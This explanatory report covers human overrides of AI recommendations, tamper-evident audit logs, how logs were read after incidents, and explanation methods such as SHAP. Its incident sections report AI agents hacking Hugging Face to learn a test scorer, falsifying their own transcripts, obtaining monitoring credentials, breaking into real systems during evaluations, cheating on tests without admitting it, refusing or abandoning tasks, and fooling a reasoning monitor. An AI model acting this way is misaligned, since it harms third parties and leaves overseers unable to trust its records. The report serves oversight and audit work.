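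The writers in The Parliament Magazine want the AI Act to require tests of human oversight, because oversight works in some applications and fails in others. The experiments proposed by Langer and colleagues would serve this purpose. Testing is the most convincing reply, and it is close to Green's demand for evidence. If an agency found that its overseers made more decisions worse than they improved, it would have to change the arrangement or stop claiming that people keep the system safe.

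Removing overrides altogether would be a mistake even where they lower average accuracy, because someone has to be able to act when the data are wrong, such as when a system wrongly records a family's history as zeros.

### Designing an override that helps

A good design makes people more likely to correct wrong recommendations without making them more likely to overturn right ones. Most changes affect both.

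The default matters because departing from it takes effort. Staff in Allegheny County investigated 58% of the calls that would have received the mandatory label before the county introduced its tool, and 71% afterwards. The score probably explains part of the increase, and the need for a supervisor's approval to override the label another part. A recommendation changes decisions even when overriding it requires no approval. *Who decides?* (Camner McKay, 2025) describes how judges in Kentucky decided differently once a bail recommendation accompanied the risk prediction, although the predictions stayed the same. A designer who doubts the recommendations can therefore show the prediction alone.

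Judges' wish to avoid blame may explain much of the Kentucky effect. Albright, who conducted the study, found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. She suggests that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. If managers investigate only the overrides that go wrong, staff will learn to follow the machine. Also reviewing a sample of harmful decisions in which staff agreed with the machine would reduce that incentive.

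Requiring a reason makes each override slightly more work. In the refund example, suppose this cuts the share of right recommendations that the employee overturns from 5% to 1%, and the share of wrong ones she corrects from 60% to 50%. She then corrects 10 decisions and spoils 9.8, so her overrides leave the number of errors almost unchanged. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recommend letting users justify their overrides and giving them data on their performance and biases.

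Clinicians who override an alert don't always disagree with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about blood pressure treatment for kidney patients, which clinicians overrode in 742 of 1,243 cases. In 88% of the overrides, they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient" as the reason. A hospital that counted these promises to follow up as disagreement would misjudge its alert. It would have to check the patients' records to learn whether the clinicians followed up.

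Time and workload limit how well people can review an AI's recommendations. The Allegheny staff had time to look at the underlying records, while the bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. One remedy is to send people fewer cases. Suppose the refund agent flags its 100 least certain recommendations, which include 15 of its 20 mistakes. If the employee reviews only those 100, with the same skill as before, she repairs 9 mistakes and spoils about 4 correct recommendations. The shop ends up with about 15 wrong decisions instead of 57, and she has ten times as long for each case. The other five mistakes still go through unreviewed, and the method works only if the agent's uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes.

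*AutoAnalysis* found that combinations of people and AI did better in experiments where each handled different parts of a task, which offers some support for dividing the work. The paper notes that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

For some decisions, it may be better to combine independent opinions from people and AI than to let people override the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled the answers of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. A doctor who has already seen the AI's answer may repeat its mistake, so pooling works best if doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing it.

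## What must an audit log record, and how is it protected from alteration?

Researchers could study overrides in courts and hospitals only because somebody had recorded what the system recommended and what the person then did. An AI agent takes many steps before anyone sees a result, so it needs a fuller record. Developers use the term "transcript" for the part of the agent's log that holds its instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and their results.

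### A complete log entry for one refund

The entry below covers the coat with the torn seam, which the refund agent wanted to refuse.

| Field | Content | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 October 2026, 10:02:14 UTC | The order of events across several systems |
| Case number | R-48213 | Which entries in the bank's or courier's records belong to this case |
| Agent and configuration | Returns agent 2.4, instructions of 1 October | Which returns policy the agent applied |
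| Model and settings | Model requested, exact version that answered, temperature 0 | Whether the provider had changed the model |
| Input | The customer's message and photograph | What the agent had to work with |
| Tool call and result | Looked up the order: delivered 1 September, no fault reported | Whether the agent received wrong data |
| Output | Proposed refusal: 41 days, limit is 30 | What the agent would have done alone |
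| Identity | Account "returns-agent-07", acting for the returns department | Whose permissions the agent used |
| Human decision | M. Keller overrode the refusal at 10:05:40; reason: seam coming apart, limit does not apply to faulty goods | Who decided, and on what grounds |
| Action and result | Paid €180 to the customer's card; payment company accepted | What happened outside the shop |

If somebody had stopped the agent, the entry would also need the time, the person, the reason and any actions already under way.

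The last row needs the amount and the recipient. A draft standard for agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) lists seven minimum fields for audit records. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that they include the requested action but not details such as who receives an email. An entry reading "refund issued" might therefore satisfy the draft without showing where the money went.

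### Why a log of outputs is not enough

If the log held only the agent's outputs, its entry for the coat would read "refused". That entry would not show whether the agent applied the policy correctly, used a wrong date from the courier, followed outdated instructions, or obeyed a hidden command in the customer's message, and each of these calls for a different response.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a fuller record helps AI models work out which faults coding agents had dealt with in fourteen tasks. Models that saw only the final code named the fault in at most 17% of runs. With the agent's record, they named it in 74% to 91%. The models with the record also received the output of a failing test, which probably explains part of the gap.

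Running the agent again is a poor substitute for a log because the output may differ. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable word, so the same input should produce the same output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial services can still return different outputs. *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) reports that in the lab's test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

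A language model can give different outputs for the same input because computers round the results of their calculations. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many requests the server is handling at once. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output. The effect is largest in models that reason at length, because a small difference in an early word can change the rest of the reasoning.

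By the time of the rerun, the provider may also have replaced the model, and the courier may have corrected the delivery date. Giving the agent the stored tool results ensures that it sees the original date. If it then refuses the coat in 97 of 100 reruns, its original refusal was probably typical, but only the log can show what it did that day.

### OpenTelemetry and its unfinished vocabulary

Records from different programs are easier to combine if their fields have the same names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines such names for the data that software reports about its own operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include names for the agent's identifier and version, the model requested, the model that answered, the conversation, and the temperature setting.

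OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out instructions and messages unless a developer turns on their recording, and OpenTelemetry warns that they may contain sensitive information. A shop that keeps the defaults will know when the agent called a model and how much text it processed, but not what the customer wrote. None of the fields for running an agent records a person's approval or override, so the shop would have to add its own.

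These names are not final. The project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. A company that uses them should record in each log the version it followed, or it may struggle to read its own records in a few years.

### How a hash chain reveals a change

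An audit log should be tamper-evident, which means people can detect a later change even if they can't prevent it. For example, if an employee sends €180 to a friend and then edits the log to show €18, people checking the log should be able to tell that it was changed.

The usual defence is a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. With a good hash function, changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

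h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint of entry number i. A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the refund in euros, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0. For the third entry, the previous fingerprint is 305 and the refund is €180. Since 7 × 305 + 180 = 2,315, the third fingerprint is 315.

| Entry | Refund | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if the third refund is changed to €18 |
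|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €40 | 040 | 040 |
| 2 | €25 | 305 | 305 |
| 3 | €180 | 315 | 153 |
| 4 | €60 | 265 | 131 |
| 5 | €15 | 870 | 932 |

If the employee changes only the amount, anyone who recalculates the third fingerprint gets 153, but the log has 315. If he also replaces 315 with 153, the fourth fingerprint no longer matches, because 7 × 153 + 60 ends in 131 and the log has 265. To hide the change, he has to recalculate every fingerprint from the third to the last. The chain then passes every internal check, and only somebody who has kept the original final fingerprint, 870, can detect the change.

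The toy function is easy to cheat, since a refund of €1,180 would also give 315. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints. There is no publicly known practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

Cutting off the end of a log is even simpler than changing an entry. If the employee deletes the fourth and fifth refunds, the other three still form a valid chain ending in 315. The shop can detect this only if someone outside the employee's control has stored the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. If the shop sends both to its accountant every hour, the employee can rewrite at most the past hour's entries unnoticed.

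If outsiders are to rely on the log, a party independent of the company should store the fingerprint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust a company that runs its own append-only log, and lists timestamping services, public transparency logs and blockchains among the alternatives. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain. For a shop, a timestamping service is probably enough. In either case, only the fingerprint has to leave the company, so customers' data can stay private.

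### Merkle trees

A customer in a dispute may want proof that the log contains her refund. With a simple hash chain, the shop would have to show her every later entry so that she could recalculate the chain to its end.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains the method, which underlies the public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check websites. With four refunds, it works as follows:

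1. The log calculates a fingerprint for each refund: A, B, C and D.
2. It combines A with B, and C with D, to make AB and CD.
3. It combines AB with CD to make a single fingerprint at the top, which the shop publishes or deposits elsewhere.

The customer who received the third refund can calculate its fingerprint, C, herself. The shop gives her the fingerprints D and AB. She combines C with D to get CD, combines that with AB, and compares the result with the published top. She can do this without seeing any other customer's refund.

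Doubling the number of log entries adds one level to the tree and one fingerprint to the proof. A log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) therefore needs about 20 fingerprints, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A fuller design by Crosby and Wallach needs about 3 kilobytes of proof for 80 million events, according to *Right to History* (2026).

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* also requires the log's keeper to prove that today's log is consistent with the one it showed earlier. Without such checks, a company could show one log to a customer and another to a regulator. These proofs help only if somebody asks for them, so the design relies on auditors to request them regularly. Speed is hardly an obstacle, since Crosby and Wallach recorded more than 1,750 events a second and the refund agent handles 600 requests a day.

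### A false record can pass every check

Fingerprints protect an entry only after it is written. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and making the agent falsify its own record as it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written, yet the hash chain verified all 28 records.

Records can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs, either for this reason or for one other, and nothing in those records showed that calls were missing.

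Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues made small alterations to 115 records, avoiding obvious traces. One of the better AI readers flagged 49% of the altered copies as altered, along with 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

Zhao gives a simple proof that an agent's log alone cannot confirm that every payment had approval. Suppose the refund agent makes an unapproved payment and leaves it out of its log. The log is then identical, including every fingerprint, to that of an agent that never made the payment, so anyone who reads only the log has to reach the same conclusion about both agents. Anyone checking the payments needs a second record, from something that every payment must pass through and that the agent doesn't control.

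A system should not be able to write or edit the record that people use to check it. The refund agent can still keep a transcript, which is useful for understanding its decisions. But the gateway that releases payments should write its own list, on a computer the agent has no password for. Passwords need particular care because OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool in July.

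The rule also applies to human approvals. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's chat window records that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for it. The agent's record shows only that its own window registered a confirmation. The shop should therefore have a separate service record each approval, with the amount and recipient. That record still cannot show what the employee understood when she clicked.

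If the server's log for that hour is lost, nobody can tell whether the approval existed. Zhao recommends leaving the question undecided and reporting the lost log as a separate failure. This seems right, because a disk failure can cause a gap without anyone being at fault, but excusing every gap would encourage people to delete logs.

### How well a second record works

Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework. They then built a system that keeps such a record, logging everything that passes between the agent's program and the model, every process the program starts and every file it changes. A script compares this record with the agent's own to find anything the agent's program left out, invented or changed.

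With rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations in records from 84 runs and raised no false alarms about invented or changed text. In an earlier set of records, it caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions defined beforehand. Adding more exceptions reduced the number of clean records flagged to one. A company that sets up such a comparison will probably need to spend some time tuning it to its own agent's log format.

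In the hardest test, the agent's program changed a failed software test into a passed one before either the model or the record received the result, so the logged conversation and the agent's record both showed a false pass. The process log revealed the change in all 11 cases because the operating system had separately reported that the test failed. For the refund agent, the bank statement provides this separate evidence, so a log of the agent's conversations can't replace it.

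The experiment covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes and assumed that the company keeping the second record was honest. An outsider who doubts the company's honesty could ask the model's provider for its own copies of the model calls. In the experiment, those copies matched the second record exactly for all 708 calls in the 84 runs.

A second record also misses any action that bypasses the system keeping it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway with two agent programs whose built-in tools were still switched on. The model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. As with Khan's external approval gate, the developer has to close every route around the gateway.

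### What detailed logs cost

Storage is usually the smallest cost of logging, but saving every request in full can multiply it, because an agent typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each of 20 steps adds 5 kilobytes, the final conversation is 100 kilobytes, but the saved requests total 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050 kilobytes. An agent that handles 600 refunds a day this way would fill about 230 gigabytes a year, which is still cheap to store. Photographs and long coding sessions take far more space. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* suggest storing large or sensitive content separately and keeping only a reference in the log, so that fewer people have access to the content.

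A customer may have a legal right to have her personal data deleted, but deleting a log entry breaks a hash chain. Kodathala's gateway stores encrypted messages and, on request, erases the encrypted content but keeps the row, so the chain still verifies. This can work if the chain covers a fingerprint of the message and not the message itself. For short data such as a phone number, the system should also mix a random secret into the fingerprint and delete the secret with the message. Otherwise, anyone could calculate the fingerprint of every possible phone number and find the match.

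After such a deletion, the shop can still prove that it made a decision at 10:02, but it can no longer reconstruct why. EU law lets a company keep data it needs for a legal claim, so the shop can refuse to delete data about a disputed refund.

Logs can also expose business secrets. For example, the agent's instructions may state the amount below which nobody checks a refund, which a fraudster could exploit. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of every event by default and lets the company disclose single events, so an auditor can read one refund and check that it belongs to the log without seeing the rest. Even a careful log may lack the model's full reasoning, because the provider may treat it as confidential and not show it to the shop.

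How long to keep a log depends on how long problems take to surface. OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages in May, but the company didn't connect them to a break-in until July. A 30-day retention period would have erased the first signs by then. But each additional month of logs adds personal data that could be stolen. One compromise is to delete messages and photographs after a few months and keep times, amounts, approvals and fingerprints for several years. The full content of disputed cases has to be kept longer, and the EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.

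### Identifying agents across services

A log is of limited use if nobody can tell which agent an entry refers to. In Zhao's example, the mail server shows four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's log lists three. A person may have used the same account, so the fourth email doesn't prove that the agent left an email out of its log.

The problem grows when agents work across several companies. The refund agent might start a second agent to file a claim with the courier, which has its own agent. Each service usually identifies a visiting program by its access token, a temporary key that lets the program act on somebody's behalf. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that the usual tokens can't link one agent's activity across different services, or a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

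*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed giving each agent a unique identifier that connects its actions to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed identifying each running instance, such as a single chat session. If a shop runs fifty copies of the same agent and one receives a malicious message, an instance identifier would distinguish that copy from the others.

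Several IETF proposals cover the details. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026) applies existing login standards to agents, and an early version, *AI-Auth* (2026), requires a unique identifier that audit records can rely on. Carleton (2026) of Anthropic, in *Workload Authorization Grant*, says that a platform must never give an old identifier to a new agent, because old log entries would then point to the wrong agent. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes signed evidence of the permission behind an action. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) describes how to send audit information with requests from one service to the next.

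All of these are drafts. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether such identifiers would work at scale, and the drafts of 2026 don't settle that. Attackers could also use identifiers to single out a particular agent and plant instructions on the websites it visits most. If somebody steals an identifier, every service that relies on it will log the wrong agent.

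## Does anyone read the logs, and what have they revealed?

Even a complete, tamper-evident log is useful only if somebody reads it, and in the best-documented cases people read the logs closely only after something had gone wrong. Outsiders have read such logs in only a few cases, one of them after the break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers examined the records on OpenAI's premises. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

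### Six days at OpenAI

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. The researchers' main records were a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw written reasoning.

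For the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They found the transcripts for only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

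For the third visit, OpenAI searched for the board's name and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The researchers found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of six more. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and records of a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Some transcripts broke off early, and others were missing a stretch that was lost when an agent's virtual computer reset.

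### What the AI readers found and missed

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read. If each of the 1,300 transcripts were only that long, one person would need more than 35 working years to read them all. The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol scanned every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and rated what it found from 1 to 5, and the researchers then checked selected passages themselves.

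They established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The test's developers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way. These impossible targets pushed agents to look for a way to cheat. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Agents considered alerting a human in only three to six transcripts, and none did.

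The AI readers made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another AI reader, asked by the researchers to review the case, suggested that the third reader's account made the behaviour sound too worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR says it might not have noticed if its AI readers had lied.

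The readers also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. For three of the twelve scans, the researchers didn't have time to read and use much of what they received.

### Altered transcripts

Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 in all. According to METR, the falsifications were meant to mislead the automated scorer, on the mistaken assumption that it would read the transcripts. The researchers found no sign that the agents were trying to mislead people in this way. All the alterations the researchers found were small tests and easy to recognise.

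These cases were easy to recognise only once somebody looked for them. An earlier scan for deception had missed them, and the researchers learned of them on their third visit. They then designed a scan to find such cases, but it still missed some, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

METR can't rule out subtler changes. It argues that if any agent had falsified a record without trace, the researchers would probably also have seen some partly successful attempts, and they saw none. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on an absence of evidence.

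### What stayed out of reach

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish thirty of these word for word. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

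Critics called the team too small and the scope too narrow, and argued that a report the company can redact is not independent. METR concedes part of this. It writes that knowing its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement during drafting and redaction. But OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, and the transcripts it supplied for the last visit led them to the falsified records. The narrow scope seems the bigger problem, because even perfect records of one week can't show whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

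METR published its requests on 28 July, a day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR asked for.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the experimental model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated |
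| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | Transcripts covering a bit over 90% of activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

METR's later work on Anthropic had similar limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave much deeper access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

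### Tesla's missing crash recording

A company can also be wrong about whether it has a record. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her companion. The car had saved a recording of the moments around the impact, but Tesla said for years that it did not have the recording.

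The victims' side then hired a forensic expert, who examined the car's computer and found that the car had sent the recording to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla found the recording on its own servers and said that failing to produce it had been a mistake. At trial, the victims' lawyers used the data to show what the car's software had detected before the impact. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, two-thirds. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million. Juries don't explain how they weigh evidence, so nobody can say how much the recording contributed.

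The expert could test Tesla's statement because the car held traces that Tesla did not control. Most of METR's evidence came from OpenAI, but Hugging Face had its own records. The Decoder reports that these showed about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The transcripts METR read match Hugging Face's account of when it shut the agents out.

### Evidence in Anthropic's own files

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest incident dated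 from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The evidence had therefore been in the records for up to three months, and Anthropic found it about a day after it started looking. The company acknowledges that it and the partner that built the tests could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations at the time, a few of them live, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward.

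In the July search, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan for traces of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

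The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. It adds that the law requires a company to report an incident only once the company knows about it. A company that never reads its logs may therefore have nothing it must report.

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude had written in its reasoning. By September, researchers had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed the behavior of one model, Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

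METR couldn't do this with OpenAI's experimental model, so its account of the agents' motives rests largely on what the agents wrote. That limitation is a good argument for METR's request to run every model involved. METR's agreement with Anthropic about the four incidents is broader. It lasts eight weeks, can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

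### Errors in the tests themselves

Government evaluators read transcripts for a different reason, to check whether their tests measure what they are supposed to measure. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* presents a case study by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Nine models each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts. Staff first read a sample of failed attempts by hand. They then recorded the length and type of messages in all the transcripts, and checked part of the set using keyword searches and a language model that labelled messages.

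The worst problem found in the logs was that one model had refused to work in about 30% of its attempts. It kept typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring had counted these refusals as failures, so UK AISI could not tell whether the model could solve those tasks. Three other models tended to give up partway through, for example by declaring a task impossible or asking the user for help.

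Refusals make a model look less capable than it is, and cheating makes it look more capable. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so reviewers have to check what the models actually did. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also looks for cheating, and it built AI reviewers to help after finding it infeasible to read every transcript by hand. CAISI has since contributed to a joint paper with UK AISI and others. The paper advises evaluators to test and improve such scanners repeatedly, according to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI.

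### People, samples and monitors

The chance of finding a problem by reading a sample of logs depends mainly on how common the problem is. If a model refuses 30% of its tasks, someone who reads ten random transcripts has a 97% chance of seeing at least one refusal. Anthropic's first three incidents, by contrast, occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, with four runs in one incident and one in each of the other two.

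| Share of runs read at random | Number of runs | Chance of including at least one of the six | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 70,503 | 98% | 23% |

These figures hold only if the reader recognises every intrusion she sees. Sampling is a sensible way to find common faults, but a search for rare ones has to cover everything, which people can't do. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 850 working years to review the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged.

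Automated monitors can cover everything, but they make errors. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, the ones that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the internet was simulated. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some accurate flags about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

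Live monitoring can work quickly when a person responds to alerts. In a case that UK AISI disclosed in August 2026, staff began reviewing an agent's activity within minutes of an alert. They found that it had submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project and ended all the runs within an hour. Over the following days, they checked all the runs using automated scans and expert reading. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 actions by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, the record of Anthropic's earliest incident had gone unread for about seven months.

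These examples all come from AI developers and evaluators. There is very little published evidence on how often ordinary deployers, such as employers, hospitals and shops, read their logs when nothing has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act includes a monitoring duty but sets no schedule for reading logs.

The shop with the refund agent could combine the methods cheaply. Software would compare every payment with the bank statement and flag anything odd, and an employee would read the flagged cases and the overrides. She would also read 20 random unflagged refunds a day to find what the software misses. If she found no mistakes in 100 of them, the error rate among all unflagged refunds would probably be below 3%. With 600 requests a day, that could still mean up to 18 wrong decisions daily.

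## What can an explanation show, and does it match what the model did?

A log can show that a program refused a loan at 10:02 and what data it had, but usually not why it refused. Operators need an explanation to learn the reason, and they may see several kinds. Suppose a bank's program scores loan applications and approves those with at least 70 points. An applicant gets 60, and a loan officer has to decide whether to override the refusal.

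| Kind of explanation | What the loan officer might see | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The weight of each input | Income +40, debt record +20 | Whether the inputs work together |
| The smallest change that would alter the result | With €250 more income a month, the program would have approved the loan | How much each input counted |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier applicants with nearly the same income and debts, two of whom stopped repaying | Whether those cases influenced the score |
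| A model simple enough to read directly | The complete scoring rule on one page | Whether the rule is a good one |
| A language model's written reasoning | A paragraph about adequate income and two missed payments | Whether the text matches what produced the result |

### Dividing a score among its inputs

A common way to calculate the weights is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a joint payout fairly among the players who earned it. Here the inputs are the players and the score is the payout. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed this into SHAP, a method that gives each input one value for each prediction. The value of input i is

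φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

n is the number of inputs, S is a group of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the score when the program is given only the inputs in S. The sum covers every such group. In effect, the method reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one adds to the score.

Suppose income alone adds 30 points, the debt record alone adds 10, and both together add 60. Two inputs can be added in two orders, and the formula gives each order a weight of one half.

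| Order | Income adds | Debt record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 30 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Debt record first | 60 − 10 = 50 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 20 |

The values add up to the full score of 60. The officer learns that income contributed twice as much as the debt record, so she might check the income figure first.

She can't see that the two inputs reinforce each other. Their separate effects total 40 points, and the program adds the other 20 only when it has both inputs. The Shapley value splits those 20 points equally between them. A program in which income always adds 40 points and the debt record always adds 20 would produce the same explanation.

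This matters if she discovers that the debt record belongs to somebody else. Without the record, the program would give a score of 30, not the 40 she would get by subtracting its 20 points. *IDP-PGFE* (2022), a physics paper that uses SHAP, warns that a Shapley value is an average contribution and doesn't predict what happens when someone removes the input. The values also don't show whether income deserves so much weight, or what the applicant could do to reach 70.

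The weights also depend on how the method hides an input. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) uses the model's expected score given only the remaining inputs. A weight of +40 therefore means that the input added 40 points relative to a typical applicant, and a different comparison group would give different weights.

With 20 inputs, the formula needs a score for about a million groups. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that SHAP therefore approximates the values, and that its general version does so by assuming the inputs are independent of each other and the model is linear. Real inputs are rarely independent, so the tool may base its weights partly on applicants who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years at the same employer.

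### The smallest change that would alter the result

The applicant will probably care more about the 10 points he is missing than the 60 he has. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to approval. Suppose each extra €100 of monthly income adds 4 points, and paying off an overdue bill of €900 adds 12. He would have got the loan either with €250 more income a month or with the bill paid. Which change is smaller depends on how the designer compares a euro of monthly income with a euro of debt.

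*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses using such explanations to understand a decision, contest it, or change a future one. Nobody has to look inside the model. A program can vary the application until the result changes, and the loan officer can check the explanation by entering the higher income herself. The EU Court of Justice has suggested that this kind of information might satisfy data protection law.

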